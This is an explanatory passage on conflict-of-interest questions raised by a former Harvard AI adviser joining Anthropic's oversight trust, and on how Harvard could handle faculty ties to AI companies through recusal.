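On 21 October Anthropic announced that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and former dean of science, had joined the trust. He had stepped down less than three weeks earlier as senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that he had helped the faculty get access to leading AI models, including Claude, in that role.

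The timing is weak evidence that Stubbs favoured Anthropic, though it looks bad. He helped arrange access to several companies' models, and the Crimson had covered the Claude agreement in April, about six months before he joined the trust. Anthropic also intends its trustees to have no financial interest in the company, so he should not gain if Harvard buys more of its products. He is a sensible choice for the trust because he uses AI in his research every day and has had to write rules for its use at a university. Harvard's business is also far too small to affect how he judges Anthropic.

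Harvard has more reason to worry than the trust does. Stubbs remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI, so an Anthropic trustee is helping to advise one of the company's customers. His successor as senior adviser, the astronomer Douglas Finkbeiner, spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. In September Harvard's president, Alan Garber, announced a $150 million investment in research. Part of it will pay for wider access to commercial AI models, so the university may soon be choosing between Anthropic and its competitors.

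Harvard would find it hard to avoid such ties altogether. The computer scientist Boaz Barak also works for OpenAI, and the physicist Michael Brenner does AI research for Google. Both hold professorships that Harvard designed to encourage links with companies. If Harvard excluded everyone with ties to AI developers, it would lose some of the people who best understand what it is buying.

Recusal would work here, unlike at the Fed, because much of a university AI committee's work has nothing to do with which company supplies the models. Stubbs and Finkbeiner could write guidance on teaching, research and cheating but stay out of contract decisions. Barak and Brenner could do the same if Harvard asked them for advice. The university would lose their opinions on which models to buy, but it could ask other scientists who use the models and have no connection to the companies selling them.
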